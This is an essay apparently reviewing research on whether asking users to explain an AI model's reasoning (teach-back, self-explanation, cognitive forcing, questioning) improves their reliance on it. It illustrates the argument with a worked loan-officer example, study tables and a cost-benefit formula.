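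To catch a wrong score, I would ask users what would make it wrong. The evidence for this comes mostly from studies of social judgements and of numbers that people had no particular reason to trust. In the one AI experiment described here, people read counterarguments instead of writing them, so users' ability to write good ones about an AI model's score has not been tested.

Asking why the score is right looks like the worst choice before a decision. It may have one use. Fernbach and colleagues found that people lost some confidence when they had no reason to offer, and a lender who can't think of a reason for a score learns that she is about to act on the number alone. If an organisation needs written reasons for its records, it could ask for them after asking what might be wrong with the score. Anderson and colleagues' account implies that a lender who writes her reasons first would already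 have an explanation to defend when she starts looking for errors.

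## Teach-back: checking the user's account and correcting it

A lender who writes a wrong explanation and gets no feedback may believe it more firmly afterwards. Teach-back adds a checker to compare the user's explanation of how the model works with a more reliable one, the reference account. If the two differ, the checker points out the difference and explains that part again. The user then revises her explanation, and they repeat this until it matches the reference account.

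The second attempt shows whether the correction got through. Chromik and colleagues' participants saw their mistakes but never got one.

Teach-back is older than explainable AI. The British cyberneticist Gordon Pask used it in the 1970s to study how people come to share an understanding of a topic. It later became a method of knowledge elicitation, getting experts to spell out what they know so that others can record it or build it into software. The interviewer explains the expert's method back to her, and she corrects him until she is satisfied with his explanation.

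### What happened when doctors tried it

Doctors and nurses ask patients to repeat instructions in their own words, because both sides tend to overestimate how much the patient has understood. Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020), in *Teach-back*, cite a study in which 77 percent of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57 percent of patients could state it correctly. Asking people whether they understood, or to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, doesn't solve this, because both rely on their own judgment. Coleman (2026), in *Does that make sense?*, a talk for clinicians, argues that relying on patients' own reports of their understanding undermines quality and safety.

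*Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* recommends that clinicians first explain why they are asking for a teach-back, using a "framing statement" that focuses on how well the two are communicating. This may reduce the patient's embarrassment. AI tools could do the same. All nine of Xuan and colleagues' interviewees wrongly applied one applicant's curves to other people, which suggests a problem with the curves as much as with the readers.

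Talevski and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of teach-back published up to July 2019, and 19 of them reported a benefit. They rated only four of the studies high quality and seven weak. In one of the weak studies, emergency patients who went through teach-back recalled 82 percent of their discharge instructions, compared with 70 percent for other patients. In another, people with diabetes remembered more immediately after teach-back but no more than the comparison group two weeks later.

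In a study of 42 people with lung disease, 86 percent used an inhaler correctly after one round of teach-back, and everyone did after two. The study had no comparison group, so a second demonstration alone might have worked as well. The evidence on hospital readmissions is even weaker. One hospital reported a fall from 18 to 13 percent, but the study had only 23 patients, so one patient could change the rate by about four points.

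*Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviewed only randomised trials and found nine, with 1,299 participants. The best evidence, which the reviewers rated as moderately certain, was that parents gave more accurate doses of medicine. But the successful programmes also gave parents aids such as picture instructions and dosing syringes, so it is unclear how much teach-back contributed. One trial isolated its effect by giving 85 caregivers the same visual advice on how much toothpaste to use and adding teach-back for about half of them. The two groups did not differ significantly in the amount they used. The trial was small and the task was easy, but the result is a reason not to credit teach-back with everything these programmes achieved.

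Şenol and colleagues also describe a 2026 meta-analysis of teach-back with adult patients. It found no consistent effect on knowledge, but weak evidence that teach-back improved healthy behaviour and self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can carry out a task. Patients who feel more capable may look after themselves better. With AI, the same effect could be harmful, because a lender who feels more capable without knowing more is still overconfident.

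### Losing confidence and gaining knowledge

Asking a user to explain a model's reasoning can lower her confidence without teaching her anything. Most of the evidence that explaining also builds knowledge comes from education research.

Michelene Chi and colleagues found in 1989 that the students who learned the most from worked physics examples were those who explained the steps to themselves as they read. This could mean that better students explain more, so in 1994 Chi's team prompted some eighth-graders to explain each line of a text about the circulatory system, while others read the text twice. The prompted students learned more, although the study had only about two dozen students.

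Bisra's thesis, *Inducing self-explanation* (2020), includes a meta-analysis she and her colleagues published in 2018, which combined this study with many later ones. Across 69 comparisons, learners who received self-explanation prompts scored an average of 0.55 standard deviations higher than those who didn't. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prompted learner would outscore about 71 percent of unprompted ones.

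The effect depended on what the prompt asked for. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) reports average effects of 0.87 for prompts to work out a concept, 0.68 for prompts to explain something, and 0.42 for prompts to justify something. "Metacognitive" prompts, which concern the learner's own thinking, had an average effect of 0.19, which was not statistically significant and came from only three comparisons. If that figure is right, asking a lender to reflect on how well she understands a model may make her more cautious without teaching her much about it.

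The effect was also larger when people studied a text (0.79) than when they solved problems (0.48) or studied worked examples (0.36). Reading an explanation of a model is closest to studying a text. But these differences come from comparing separate studies, which also differed in their subject matter and students.

A prompt may not need to mention the material. Bisra had 126 people read passages online with general prompts that would suit any text, prompts about the specific passage, or no prompts. The people given general prompts scored best on short-answer questions. If this carries over to AI, a designer could use one prompt for every applicant.

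Learners in these studies studied accurate material and often explained it with no one checking, so the average effect doesn't show what a checker adds. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) gives more relevant evidence. This meta-analysis found small to moderate gains in mathematics immediately after the lesson, and larger ones when learners had help producing good explanations. There was much less evidence that the gains lasted or appeared in ordinary classrooms.

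When teach-back works, a user's rating of her understanding may fall as she finds a gap and rise again as she fills it. If her final rating equals her first, she may have learned a lot or nothing.

### Three rounds with the lender

Suppose the lender has just seen the applicant with two late payments, a short credit history and a steady salary, whom the model scored at 40 percent. She writes, "Credit history decides everything."

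The checker tests her sentence by turning it into a prediction. If credit history decides everything, any two applicants with the same history should get the same score. The checker then looks for two applicants with the same history whose scores are far apart. For a model as small as Chromik and colleagues', a program can search every possible applicant.

In this invented example, the checker removes the late payments, changes nothing else, and asks the lender to predict the new score before showing her the model's. Committing to an answer first makes it harder for her to feel that she knew it all along. The applicants in the table all have a steady salary.

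| Round | The lender's account | New applicant | Her prediction | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit history decides everything | Short history, no late payments | 40% | 18% |
| 2 | Two late payments add 22 points | Long history, two late payments | 32% | 16% |
| 3 | Two late payments add 22 points with a short history and 6 with a long one | Short history, one late payment | 29% | 30% |

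After the first round, the checker points out that the history stayed the same while the score fell by 22 points. The lender revises her account to include late payments. The checker then tells her that someone with a long history and no late payments scores 10 percent, so she adds 22 and predicts 32 percent with late payments. The model gives 16 percent, and she learns that late payments count for much less when the history is long. In the third round, she assumes that one late payment has half the effect of two, and her prediction is within a point of the model's score.

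She still doesn't know how salary affects the model's decision, because the checker never changed it. Her last prediction could also have been lucky. A careful checker would cover salary too and test her on several new applicants, perhaps again two weeks later, since the diabetes patients' advantage had disappeared by then. Each extra round takes time, so a designer has to decide how much accuracy is enough.

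The choice of test case also matters. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* first tried its method on 80 computer science students, using randomly chosen cases from a diabetes dataset. The cases differed so much that students couldn't apply what they had just learned, and the numerical thresholds were hard to remember. The main study instead changed one to three details of a case the participant had just seen.

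### Where the reference account comes from

*Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defines a successful explanation as one that brings the user's internal model of an AI system closer to the system itself. To check this, someone has to know what the system does. A complete table of scores is enough for the small loan model, because the checker can compare any prediction with it.

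A simplified explanation is a worse reference for checking the user's account. If the checker relied on Shapley values, which are averages, it would accept "a black mark always adds 35 points" even when the effect depends on the applicant's address, and the lender would leave with a misconception that the checker had confirmed.

No one can write out such a table for a large language model, and the model's stated reasons may not describe how it reached its answer. A checker can use a textbook description to correct a user's general account of how such models produce text. For a particular answer, the checker can test only what the user's account predicts about the model's behaviour. If she thinks the chatbot advised against a loan because of the late payments, the checker can ask her to predict the advice without them, then delete them and ask the chatbot several times, since its replies vary.

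If the advice stays the same, her account is probably wrong or incomplete. If the advice changes, the late payments mattered, but something else may have too. The result may also stop being true when the developer updates the chatbot.

In medicine, the nurse knows the correct dose, but a checker for the loan model knows only what the model will output, which may be wrong about the applicant. A lender could pass every round by predicting the model's wrong scores as accurately as its right ones, without being able to tell which are wrong.

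### What the tool shows the user

The lender can learn where the model goes wrong only if the screen shows her its mistakes. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) presents a Self-Explanation Scorecard that ranks AI systems by how much they help users explain the system to themselves. It does not score the users. The loan examples in the table are illustrations.

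| Level | What the system offers | On the lender's screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No explanation | The score alone |
| 2 | Features | Shading on the details that affected the score |
| 3 | Successes | Past applicants whom the model scored well |
| 4 | Mechanisms | A page on how the model works in general |
| 5 | The AI's reasoning | The rules or weights behind a score |
| 6 | Failures | Applicants the model rated safe who then defaulted |
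| 7 | Comparisons | The same applicant with and without late payments |
| 8 | Diagnoses of failures | Why the model rated those defaulters safe |

The worked loop relies on comparisons (level 7). It leaves out failures (level 6) and their diagnoses (level 8). A checker could ask the lender to predict which of two applicants the model got wrong, then show her what happened to each.

Mueller and colleagues claim that higher levels generally give users more relevant information, not that a higher level always works better. They have found that the scorecard helps developers see the strengths and weaknesses of their systems, but they report no test of whether users of higher-scoring systems understand more.

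A checker also has to find out what the user believes. Mueller and colleagues mention testing people's knowledge directly and asking them why an AI system might fail. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, see promise in having people predict an AI's decisions and then interviewing them. The interview matters because a user can make the right prediction for the wrong reason. Someone who thinks only salary matters will predict correctly whenever salary and the other details favour the same decision.

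### Conversations about a model

Two experiments have tested parts of teach-back with AI systems. In both, the participants asked questions, but nobody had to explain the model back.

The main study in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* used a random forest that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants predicted the model's output for a person, saw the actual output with explanations, then predicted the output again after the person's data was slightly changed. One group read all the explanations in a report, while the other chose questions from a list and got answers in a chat window. In a final test without explanations, the chat group predicted the model's outputs better (p = 0.004). The groups did not differ significantly in confidence or in how well they thought they understood the model.

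The researchers recruited 200 people and analysed data from 107. Among other exclusions, they dropped people who justified their answers in the final test with a detail that had no effect on the model. This was meant to remove inattentive participants, but it also removed some who had paid attention and misunderstood, so the results apply best to people who had already grasped something about the model.

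Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) tested open conversation in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* They showed 120 people explanations of three image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. All three gave the same answers, but their explanations, made with either LIME or Grad-CAM, highlighted different parts of the picture. Participants had to pick the most accurate classifier from the highlighting. Half of them then spent about 15 minutes chatting with a human expert they thought was an AI system, while the other half spent 15 minutes reading the explanations alone.

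| Method and group | Correct choices before | Correct choices after | Self-rated understanding before (out of 7) | Self-rated understanding after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% | 4.03 | 5.30 |
| LIME, reading | 37% | 40% | 4.57 | 4.60 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% | 4.17 | 5.43 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% | 79% | 4.07 | 4.40 |

Conversation improved people's choices and raised their ratings of their own understanding, while reading alone did little for either. The two conversation groups ended with almost the same ratings, even though people who saw LIME explanations still chose wrongly nearly half the time. Trust in the explanations also rose by about the same amount in both groups. A helpful expert can leave people feeling that they understand a method they still can't use reliably. The expert could have noticed this gap by asking them to make a choice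 during the conversation and explain it.

### Language models as checkers and pupils

Human experts are too expensive to sit beside every lender, so a language model is an obvious choice for the checker. Eleftheriou and colleagues' chatbot already does part of the job by commenting on users' explanations of a subject. In other work, people teach the AI. In *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (2022), the user asks a program called TeachMe a question she already knows the answer to. If TeachMe gets it wrong, she looks through its reasoning for the mistaken belief and corrects it, and the program stores the correction for later questions. *Talking Back* (2025) proposes that people explain their own judgements to AI systems, so that the systems learn to reason more as people do.

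Neither design checks the user's understanding of the AI. To find TeachMe's mistaken belief, the user has to follow its reasoning, which could teach her something about the AI. But TeachMe treats the user as the authority, so she can teach it her own mistakes.

If the same language model gives an answer and judges the user's explanation of it, it may approve an explanation that repeats its own mistake. The New York lawyer ran into this problem with ChatGPT. For the loan model, a designer could have a language model turn the lender's sentences into a prediction, then compare that prediction with the loan model's score. The language model could still misread what she wrote, so the screen should show her the prediction and let her correct it before the score appears.

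## Whether lower confidence leads to better decisions about relying on AI

Suppose the lender has explained the model, a checker has corrected her, and she is now less sure that she understands how it scores people. Her decisions will improve only if this doubt makes her check the scores more carefully or accept fewer of them. The change also has to affect wrong scores more than right ones.

Lower confidence may not change behaviour. In Elsayed and Verheyen's study, students became less sure that they understood ChatGPT but kept their plans for using it. Even when lower confidence does change behaviour, it can easily make people's decisions worse, as simple arithmetic shows.

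### A hundred applicants

Suppose a model gives a yes-or-no verdict on each of 100 loan applicants and is right about 80 of them. The table compares a lender's decisions before she is asked to explain the model's reasoning with two ways her decisions might change afterward. There are only two possible answers, so she decides correctly whenever she accepts a right verdict or rejects a wrong one.

| The lender | Right verdicts accepted (of 80) | Wrong verdicts accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions |
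|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt | 76 | 16 | 76 + 4 = 80 |
| After it, if she doubts every verdict more | 68 | 12 | 68 + 8 = 76 |
| After it, if she spots errors better | 76 | 10 | 76 + 10 = 86 |

The doubtful lender makes fewer correct decisions overall, but a study that measured only overreliance would count her as a success. She accepts 60 percent of the wrong verdicts, down from 80 percent, and 85 percent of the right ones, down from 95 percent. Because there are four right verdicts for every wrong one, she loses eight correct decisions and gains four in every 100 verdicts.

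When she newly rejects a verdict, she makes one more correct decision if the verdict was wrong and one fewer if it was right. The prompt therefore helps only if more than half of the newly rejected verdicts are wrong. The doubtful lender newly rejects twelve, and four of them are wrong. This is better than rejecting at random, since only 16 of the 92 verdicts she used to accept were wrong, but it still lowers her score. It is harder to benefit from rejecting advice when there are more than two possible answers, because someone can reject wrong advice and then choose a different wrong answer.

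Real users often fall short of this standard. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right 75 percent of the time and overrode it in 30.5 percent of trials. About two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. By these figures, participants decided correctly about 64 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if they had always accepted the advice. Breaking the advice down by type of data and adding explanations raised the share of correct decisions from 61.8 to 66.9 percent, but only because people followed the AI more often. They got no better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice.

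### How much people rely and how well they choose

The example so far includes verdicts the lender would have reached on her own. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when its answer differs from theirs. They leave out cases where the two agree because nobody can tell whose answer the person followed.

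Suppose the lender, deciding alone, would be right about 70 of the 100 applicants. She and the model are both right about 60 and both wrong about 10, so they disagree about the other 30. The model is right about 20 of these and she is right about 10. If her files let her settle every disagreement correctly, she would be right about 90 applicants. If she always followed the model, she would be right about 80, so using her own judgement helps only if she is then right about more than 80.

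Guo and colleagues divide a person's shortfall from the best possible score into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, they calculate the best score anyone could get while following the model exactly as often as that person does.

| The lender | Followed the model when it was right (of 20) | Followed it when it was wrong (of 10) | Her score | Best score at her reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
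|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt | 16 | 6 | 80 | 88 | 2 | 8 |
| Doubts every verdict more | 8 | 2 | 76 | 80 | 10 | 4 |
| Spots errors better | 16 | 0 | 86 | 86 | 4 | 0 |

Before the prompt, she follows the model in 22 of the 30 disagreements. If those 22 included all 20 in which the model is right, she would score 88. So she loses two points by following the model slightly too often and eight by choosing badly when to follow it. When she doubts everything more, she follows it in only ten disagreements, and the reliance loss rises from two points to ten.

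After the prompt, she is no better at judging when to disagree with the AI, although her discrimination loss halves. Someone who disagreed equally often but at random would score about 77 before the prompt and 73 after it, and she beats that by a little under three points both times.

This way of counting also explains how two seemingly conflicting findings can both be true. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little, yet researchers who count errors mostly find overreliance. The doubtful lender, for example, accepts 12 wrong verdicts, but she would do better if she accepted more verdicts overall.

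Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, by Bansal's team, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. They followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. They lost more by following it on the wrong questions, so a prompt that only made them follow it less would barely have helped. In another, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even choosing perfectly between its answers and their own would have improved very little on the AI alone, so a prompt that made people doubt it could hardly have helped.

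People can learn to make better decisions about when to rely on a model, though. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also used law school admission questions, with a model that was right on 60 percent of them. People who saw only its predictions scored 48.5 percent. Those who also read explanations written by a language model scored 72.5 percent. They agreed with the model on 89 percent of the questions it got right and answered correctly on 47.5 percent of those it got wrong.

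That group also rated their own understanding highest, at 4.40. A prompt that lowered those ratings might have reduced confidence that was doing no harm. On this kind of question, readers can check an explanation against the text in front of them. An explanation of a credit score is harder to check, which may be why the loan experiment by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju found the opposite.

### Doubting the model and doubting oneself

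Ibrahim and colleagues group the influences on reliance by whether they affect the user's confidence in the model, her confidence in her own judgement, or what she stands to gain or lose. Asking a lender to explain the model's reasoning could make her doubt the model and follow its scores less, or doubt her own judgement and rely on the model more. It could also make her doubt both, since explaining one thing lowers people's confidence about others.

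*Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion* (Meyers, Turpin and colleagues, 2020), mentioned earlier, is a reason to take self-doubt seriously. The research began with 204 Americans, who rated their agreement with statements such as "Trade with China makes most Americans better off" on a five-point scale. They then saw how 100 economists or 100 members of the public had supposedly answered, and rated the statement again. People moved towards the majority by about the same amount for either group. Those who said they trusted economists did not move further towards them.

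In the next study, 399 people first tried to explain how trade with China affects the American economy. Those who then saw the economists' answers moved 0.33 points towards them, while those who saw the same answers from the public moved 0.11 points. In a third study, some people instead tried to explain how a city recycles its waste. They moved 0.23 points towards the economists and 0.02 towards the public. In a Q&A published by the University of Waterloo, the researchers said they were surprised that failing to explain an unrelated topic had this effect.

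The researchers suggest that failing to explain something makes people feel ignorant in general, but their fourth study casts doubt on this. Some of its 1,000 participants wrote why they held their opinion, a task intended as a comparison that would not expose ignorance. They favoured the economists as much as participants who had explained how the economy or a helicopter works. The researchers suspected that people who give reasons for an economic view end up explaining how the economy works. It is also possible that writing about almost anything makes people more receptive to experts. The physical act of writing is not enough, since people in the fifth study who only copied out a text did not favour the economists.

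In the 100-applicant example, a lender whose doubt made her defer to the model completely would score 80, the same as before the prompt. But she would stop catching the model's mistakes, and the organisation would be paying for a check she no longer does.

No one seems to have repeated these studies with AI in place of the economists. The economists gave nearly unanimous answers, and the researchers treated moving towards those answers as the sensible response. Participants never had to notice that an expert was wrong. The studies show that doubt can lead people to a better source, but a lender who uses one model all day needs to judge whether to trust it in each case.

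Self-confidence doesn't always affect reliance on AI in the way one might expect. In an experiment by Schaffer's team, people who considered themselves very familiar with a task reported more trust in an intelligent assistant but relied on it less. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research by Ma and colleagues in which people whose self-confidence matched their ability relied on AI more rationally and performed better with it. This suggests that designers should help users judge their own ability accurately, which for some users means becoming more confident.

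### Showing people that they overrate themselves

In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), He, Kuiper and Gadiraju tried to correct people's confidence and then measured their reliance on AI. They gave 249 people difficult logic questions, each with a short argument and four possible answers. Participants answered each question alone, saw an AI's answer, and could then change theirs. After six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right. The AI was right on four of the six.

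People who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answer in 32 percent of disagreements, compared with 53 percent for people who estimated accurately. They also got fewer questions right, 45 percent compared with 61 percent. This suggests that people who overrate their ability rely on AI too little. But the grouping exaggerates the gap. The researchers subtracted each person's actual score from their estimate, so anyone who did badly through bad luck was more likely to count as overestimating.

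About half the participants then took a tutorial of four more questions. After each one, they saw the right answer and, if theirs was wrong, an explanation of why. Then everyone answered another six questions with the AI's help. The table shows the results for people with inaccurate estimates who took the tutorial.

| Estimate of own score | Measure | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
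| Too high (50 people) | Questions right | 46% | 51% |
| Too high | Switched to the AI when it was right | 24% | 36% |
| Too high | Kept own right answer when the AI was wrong | 29% | 52% |
| Too low (37 people) | Questions right | 73% | 55% |
| Too low | Switched to the AI when it was right | 68% | 45% |
| Too low | Kept own right answer when the AI was wrong | 72% | 30% |

The tutorial made people's estimates more accurate, reducing their average error from 1.67 questions to 1.14. People who had overrated themselves seemed to get better at taking good advice and refusing bad advice, though none of these gains met the strict threshold the researchers set. People who had underrated themselves became much worse at both. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju suggest that these people learned they were good at the task and began to feel superior to the AI.

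Much of this pattern could be regression to the mean, because the researchers grouped people partly by how well they did on their first six answers. The fairest test, comparing everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't, showed no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

The researchers also report that changes in people's self-assessment accounted for 59 percent of the improvement in accuracy among those who had overrated themselves. This figure is weaker evidence than it may seem that better self-knowledge improves decisions. Self-assessment here is the estimated score minus the actual score, so a higher actual score lowers it even if the estimate stays the same.

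The tutorial also differs from an explanation prompt because it told people how good they were at logic questions and didn't test whether they understood the AI. The equivalent for the lender would be to show her how often her own loan decisions had turned out well. That might be worth doing, but it wouldn't tell her whether she could explain the model.

Doubt about particular cases may be more useful than general doubt. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju cite work in which Chiang's team gave people a short lesson on how a model's performance can vary with the kind of data it receives. Those people accepted wrong advice less often on cases unlike the model's training data. A lender who learns that the model was trained on data from few self-employed applicants, for example, knows to question its scores for them.

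### Making people think before they accept

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing, a term from medicine for steps that interrupt a quick judgement, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. Their 199 participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of carbohydrate and flavour. It picked the right ingredient for 75 percent of the meals.

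The researchers compared three forcing designs. In one, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they chose their own answer first and could then revise it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear. Some participants instead saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
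|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | does not apply | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance, but on the meals the AI got wrong, they still did far worse than people who had never seen its mistakes. Across all the meals, they did no better than people who saw the explanations at once. When the AI was right, people in the forcing designs found the right ingredient about 67 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the others. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, a rough calculation from the averages suggests that this small loss cancelled most of the larger gain on the meals it got wrong. The doubtful lender has the same problem, but her losses outweigh her gains.

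None of the designs asked people to explain anything. Choosing an answer first comes closest, because it gives people a view to compare with the AI's. But it did not work significantly better than making people wait, so the benefit may have come from having time to think. In He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju's loan experiment, everyone decided first, but the groups with explanations still gave up most of their right answers when the model was wrong. In a study that Guo and colleagues also reanalysed, Fogliato's team asked people to predict whether a defendant would be arrested again. The team found no clear difference in accuracy between people who made a prediction before seeing an AI's recommendation and people who saw it straight away.

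Participants rated the forcing designs, which made them think, as more complex than the simple explanations (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also rated them slightly lower for trust and for wanting to use the system often, though those differences could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A company that chose between prompts based on users' preferences could easily end up with the one that helps users catch the fewest errors.

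Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of forcing depends on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11 percent of the time in the forcing designs, compared with 2 percent with simple explanations. For people low in the trait, the rates were 6 percent and 3 percent, and the difference was not significant. The researchers conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who already like to think.

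On their other measure, the two groups improved by nearly the same amount. The rate of finding the right ingredient rose from 8 to 29 percent among people high in need for cognition and from 9 to 26 percent among the rest. The first group benefited most but also disliked the forcing designs most. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56, while the other group's stayed at 3.93. Explaining a model's reasoning takes more thought than waiting 30 seconds, so I expect differences between users to be at least as large, but no one has measured them.

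### Questions and accountability

An AI can also get people to do some of the reasoning themselves by asking them questions. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements were logically sound. An AI gave some of them an explanation and gave others the explanation rephrased as a question. For the lender, "two late payments suggest that he is short of money" might become "if someone has paid late twice, does it follow that he can't afford the loan?" People who got questions judged more accurately than those who got explanations.

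The MIT Media Lab's project page for *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* calls these questions "AI-supported self-explanations". The name partly fits, because the reader has to supply the last step herself. But she explains why a statement does or doesn't hold up, and learns nothing about how the AI reached its view. The AI in the experiment was also always right, so its questions steered people towards correct answers. Questions from a mistaken AI might steer people towards wrong answers just as well, and the experiment can't show whether questions help people resist bad advice.

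*Questions* (2025) proposes a "reflection machine" that would question decision-makers about a pending decision and the AI's recommendation. The paper classifies the questions the machine could ask but does not test the design. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several interfaces and found that asking people to reflect on their own confidence made no significant difference to how well they matched their reliance to the AI's accuracy. The researchers suggest that people struggled to connect how sure they felt with how often the AI was right. If an explanation prompt only made the lender feel less sure, she would have the same difficulty.

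A written justification differs from all of these because someone else may read it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied this kind of accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. People using such aids can miss problems that the aid fails to report, or follow its wrong instructions even when better information is available. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors.

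This is encouraging for written justifications, but the study is old and its aid was much simpler than a modern AI model. The effect of accountability also depends on what the reader will accept. If the lender's manager is satisfied with "the model gave him 40 percent", having to justify decisions could make the lender follow the model more closely, because agreeing with it is the easiest choice to defend.

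### The experiment that is missing

The most direct test would be to ask people to write why an AI gave its advice, or why they are accepting it, and then measure how often they accept right and wrong advice. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind from 2025 or 2026, but one would be easy to miss because researchers study similar prompts under names such as reflection, friction and forcing. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* comes close. Its participants wrote reasons for their predictions of a model's answers, but Hong and Roth did not test the effect of writing reasons or measure whether participants relied on the model.

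A good experiment could use the lender's task. Each participant would judge 40 loan applicants, deciding alone first and then seeing the verdict of a model that is right 80 percent of the time. Recording the first decision shows where the person and the model disagree, which Guo and colleagues' method requires. The researchers would then assign people at random to one of five groups:

- People who write nothing before making their final decision.
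- People who copy out a short text, to account for the extra time and effort.
- People who explain how the model works, step by step.
- People who write why the model gave this verdict.
- People who write what would make the verdict wrong.

Participants would rate their understanding of the model separately from their confidence in their own judgement, because doubt about their understanding should make them rely on the model less, while doubt about their judgement should make them rely on it more. If explaining the model lowered their ratings of understanding without changing their decisions, the prompt would have failed in the same way as the one Elsayed and Verheyen gave their students. If people rejected more verdicts but were no better at picking out the wrong ones, the prompt would have made them like the doubtful lender. People who wrote why the model gave its verdict might even accept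 more wrong verdicts than those who wrote nothing, since explaining a conclusion can strengthen belief in it.

The experiment would have to be larger than most of those described here. Suppose people start at 80 percent correct and a prompt raises this to 82 percent. Researchers would need about 6,000 decisions in each group, or 150 people judging 40 applicants each, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the gain. This calculation treats every decision as independent, so the number needed is probably higher. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju's loan experiment had about 610 decisions in each group.

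A drop in overreliance is much easier to detect. If people accept the model's wrong verdict in 60 percent of the disagreements where it is wrong, researchers need fewer than 400 such disagreements in each group to detect a fall to 50 percent. This may be one reason Buçinca and colleagues could show that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but not that it improved decisions overall. A small experiment on explanation prompts could easily report the same result, and readers would not know whether the prompt had helped lenders spot errors or made them doubt everything.

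## What the prompts cost in time and effort

The best figures on how long people take to explain an AI model come from Chromik and colleagues, whose online participants took 6.7 minutes on average to write 50 to 100 words about the loan model. A loan officer who wrote that much about each of 40 applicants a day would spend almost four and a half hours writing. At the moderated participants' pace of 10.9 minutes per explanation, she would need more than seven hours.

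Those participants were describing the whole model for the first time, so an account of one score could be shorter. But even at a minute and a half each, 40 accounts would take an hour. The online times had a standard deviation of 4.9 minutes, so some people would take much longer than others.

| When the lender has to explain | Accounts | Time at 6.7 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | 40 a day | 4 hours 28 minutes a day |
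| One case in 20 | 2 a day | 13 minutes a day |
| Once, when she first uses the model | 1 in all | 6.7 minutes in all |

The single exercise takes the least time, although the last row includes only the writing time. The full online session lasted 28.5 minutes on average. One exercise suits a question about how the model works in general, because the answer is the same for every applicant. Wilson's students were still less sure of themselves a week after explaining household devices, so some of the effect may last. But an exercise on the lender's first day won't help her notice six months later that an applicant's file contains someone else's late payments.

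Prompting the lender to explain one case in 20 takes little time and effort, but if she thinks harder only about those cases, she gets only a twentieth of the benefit. If a prompt appears before she decides, she knows which case needs care. Prompting her unpredictably after she decides could increase the benefit, because she would have a reason to be ready to explain all 40 cases.

### When a prompt is worth the time

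Whether a prompt pays depends on how often it stops people from accepting wrong advice, how often it stops them from accepting right advice, and how long it takes. For a yes-or-no decision, the average gain per case is:

gain = (p × a × L) − ((1 − p) × b × L) − c

Here p is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, and L is the loss from a wrong decision. The prompt lowers people's acceptance rate by a for wrong advice and by b for right advice. The last term, c, is the value of the time the prompt takes.

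In the earlier example of 100 applicants, the model was wrong about 20, so p is 0.2. The table applies the rule to the lender who became more doubtful of every verdict and to the one who got better at spotting errors.

| | Doubts every verdict more | Spots errors better |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in accepting wrong verdicts (a) | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Drop in accepting right verdicts (b) | 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10 | 0 |
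| Gain from rejecting wrong verdicts | 0.2 × 0.20 × L = 0.04L | 0.2 × 0.30 × L = 0.06L |
| Loss from rejecting right verdicts | 0.8 × 0.10 × L = 0.08L | 0 |
| Total before the cost of time | −0.04L | +0.06L |

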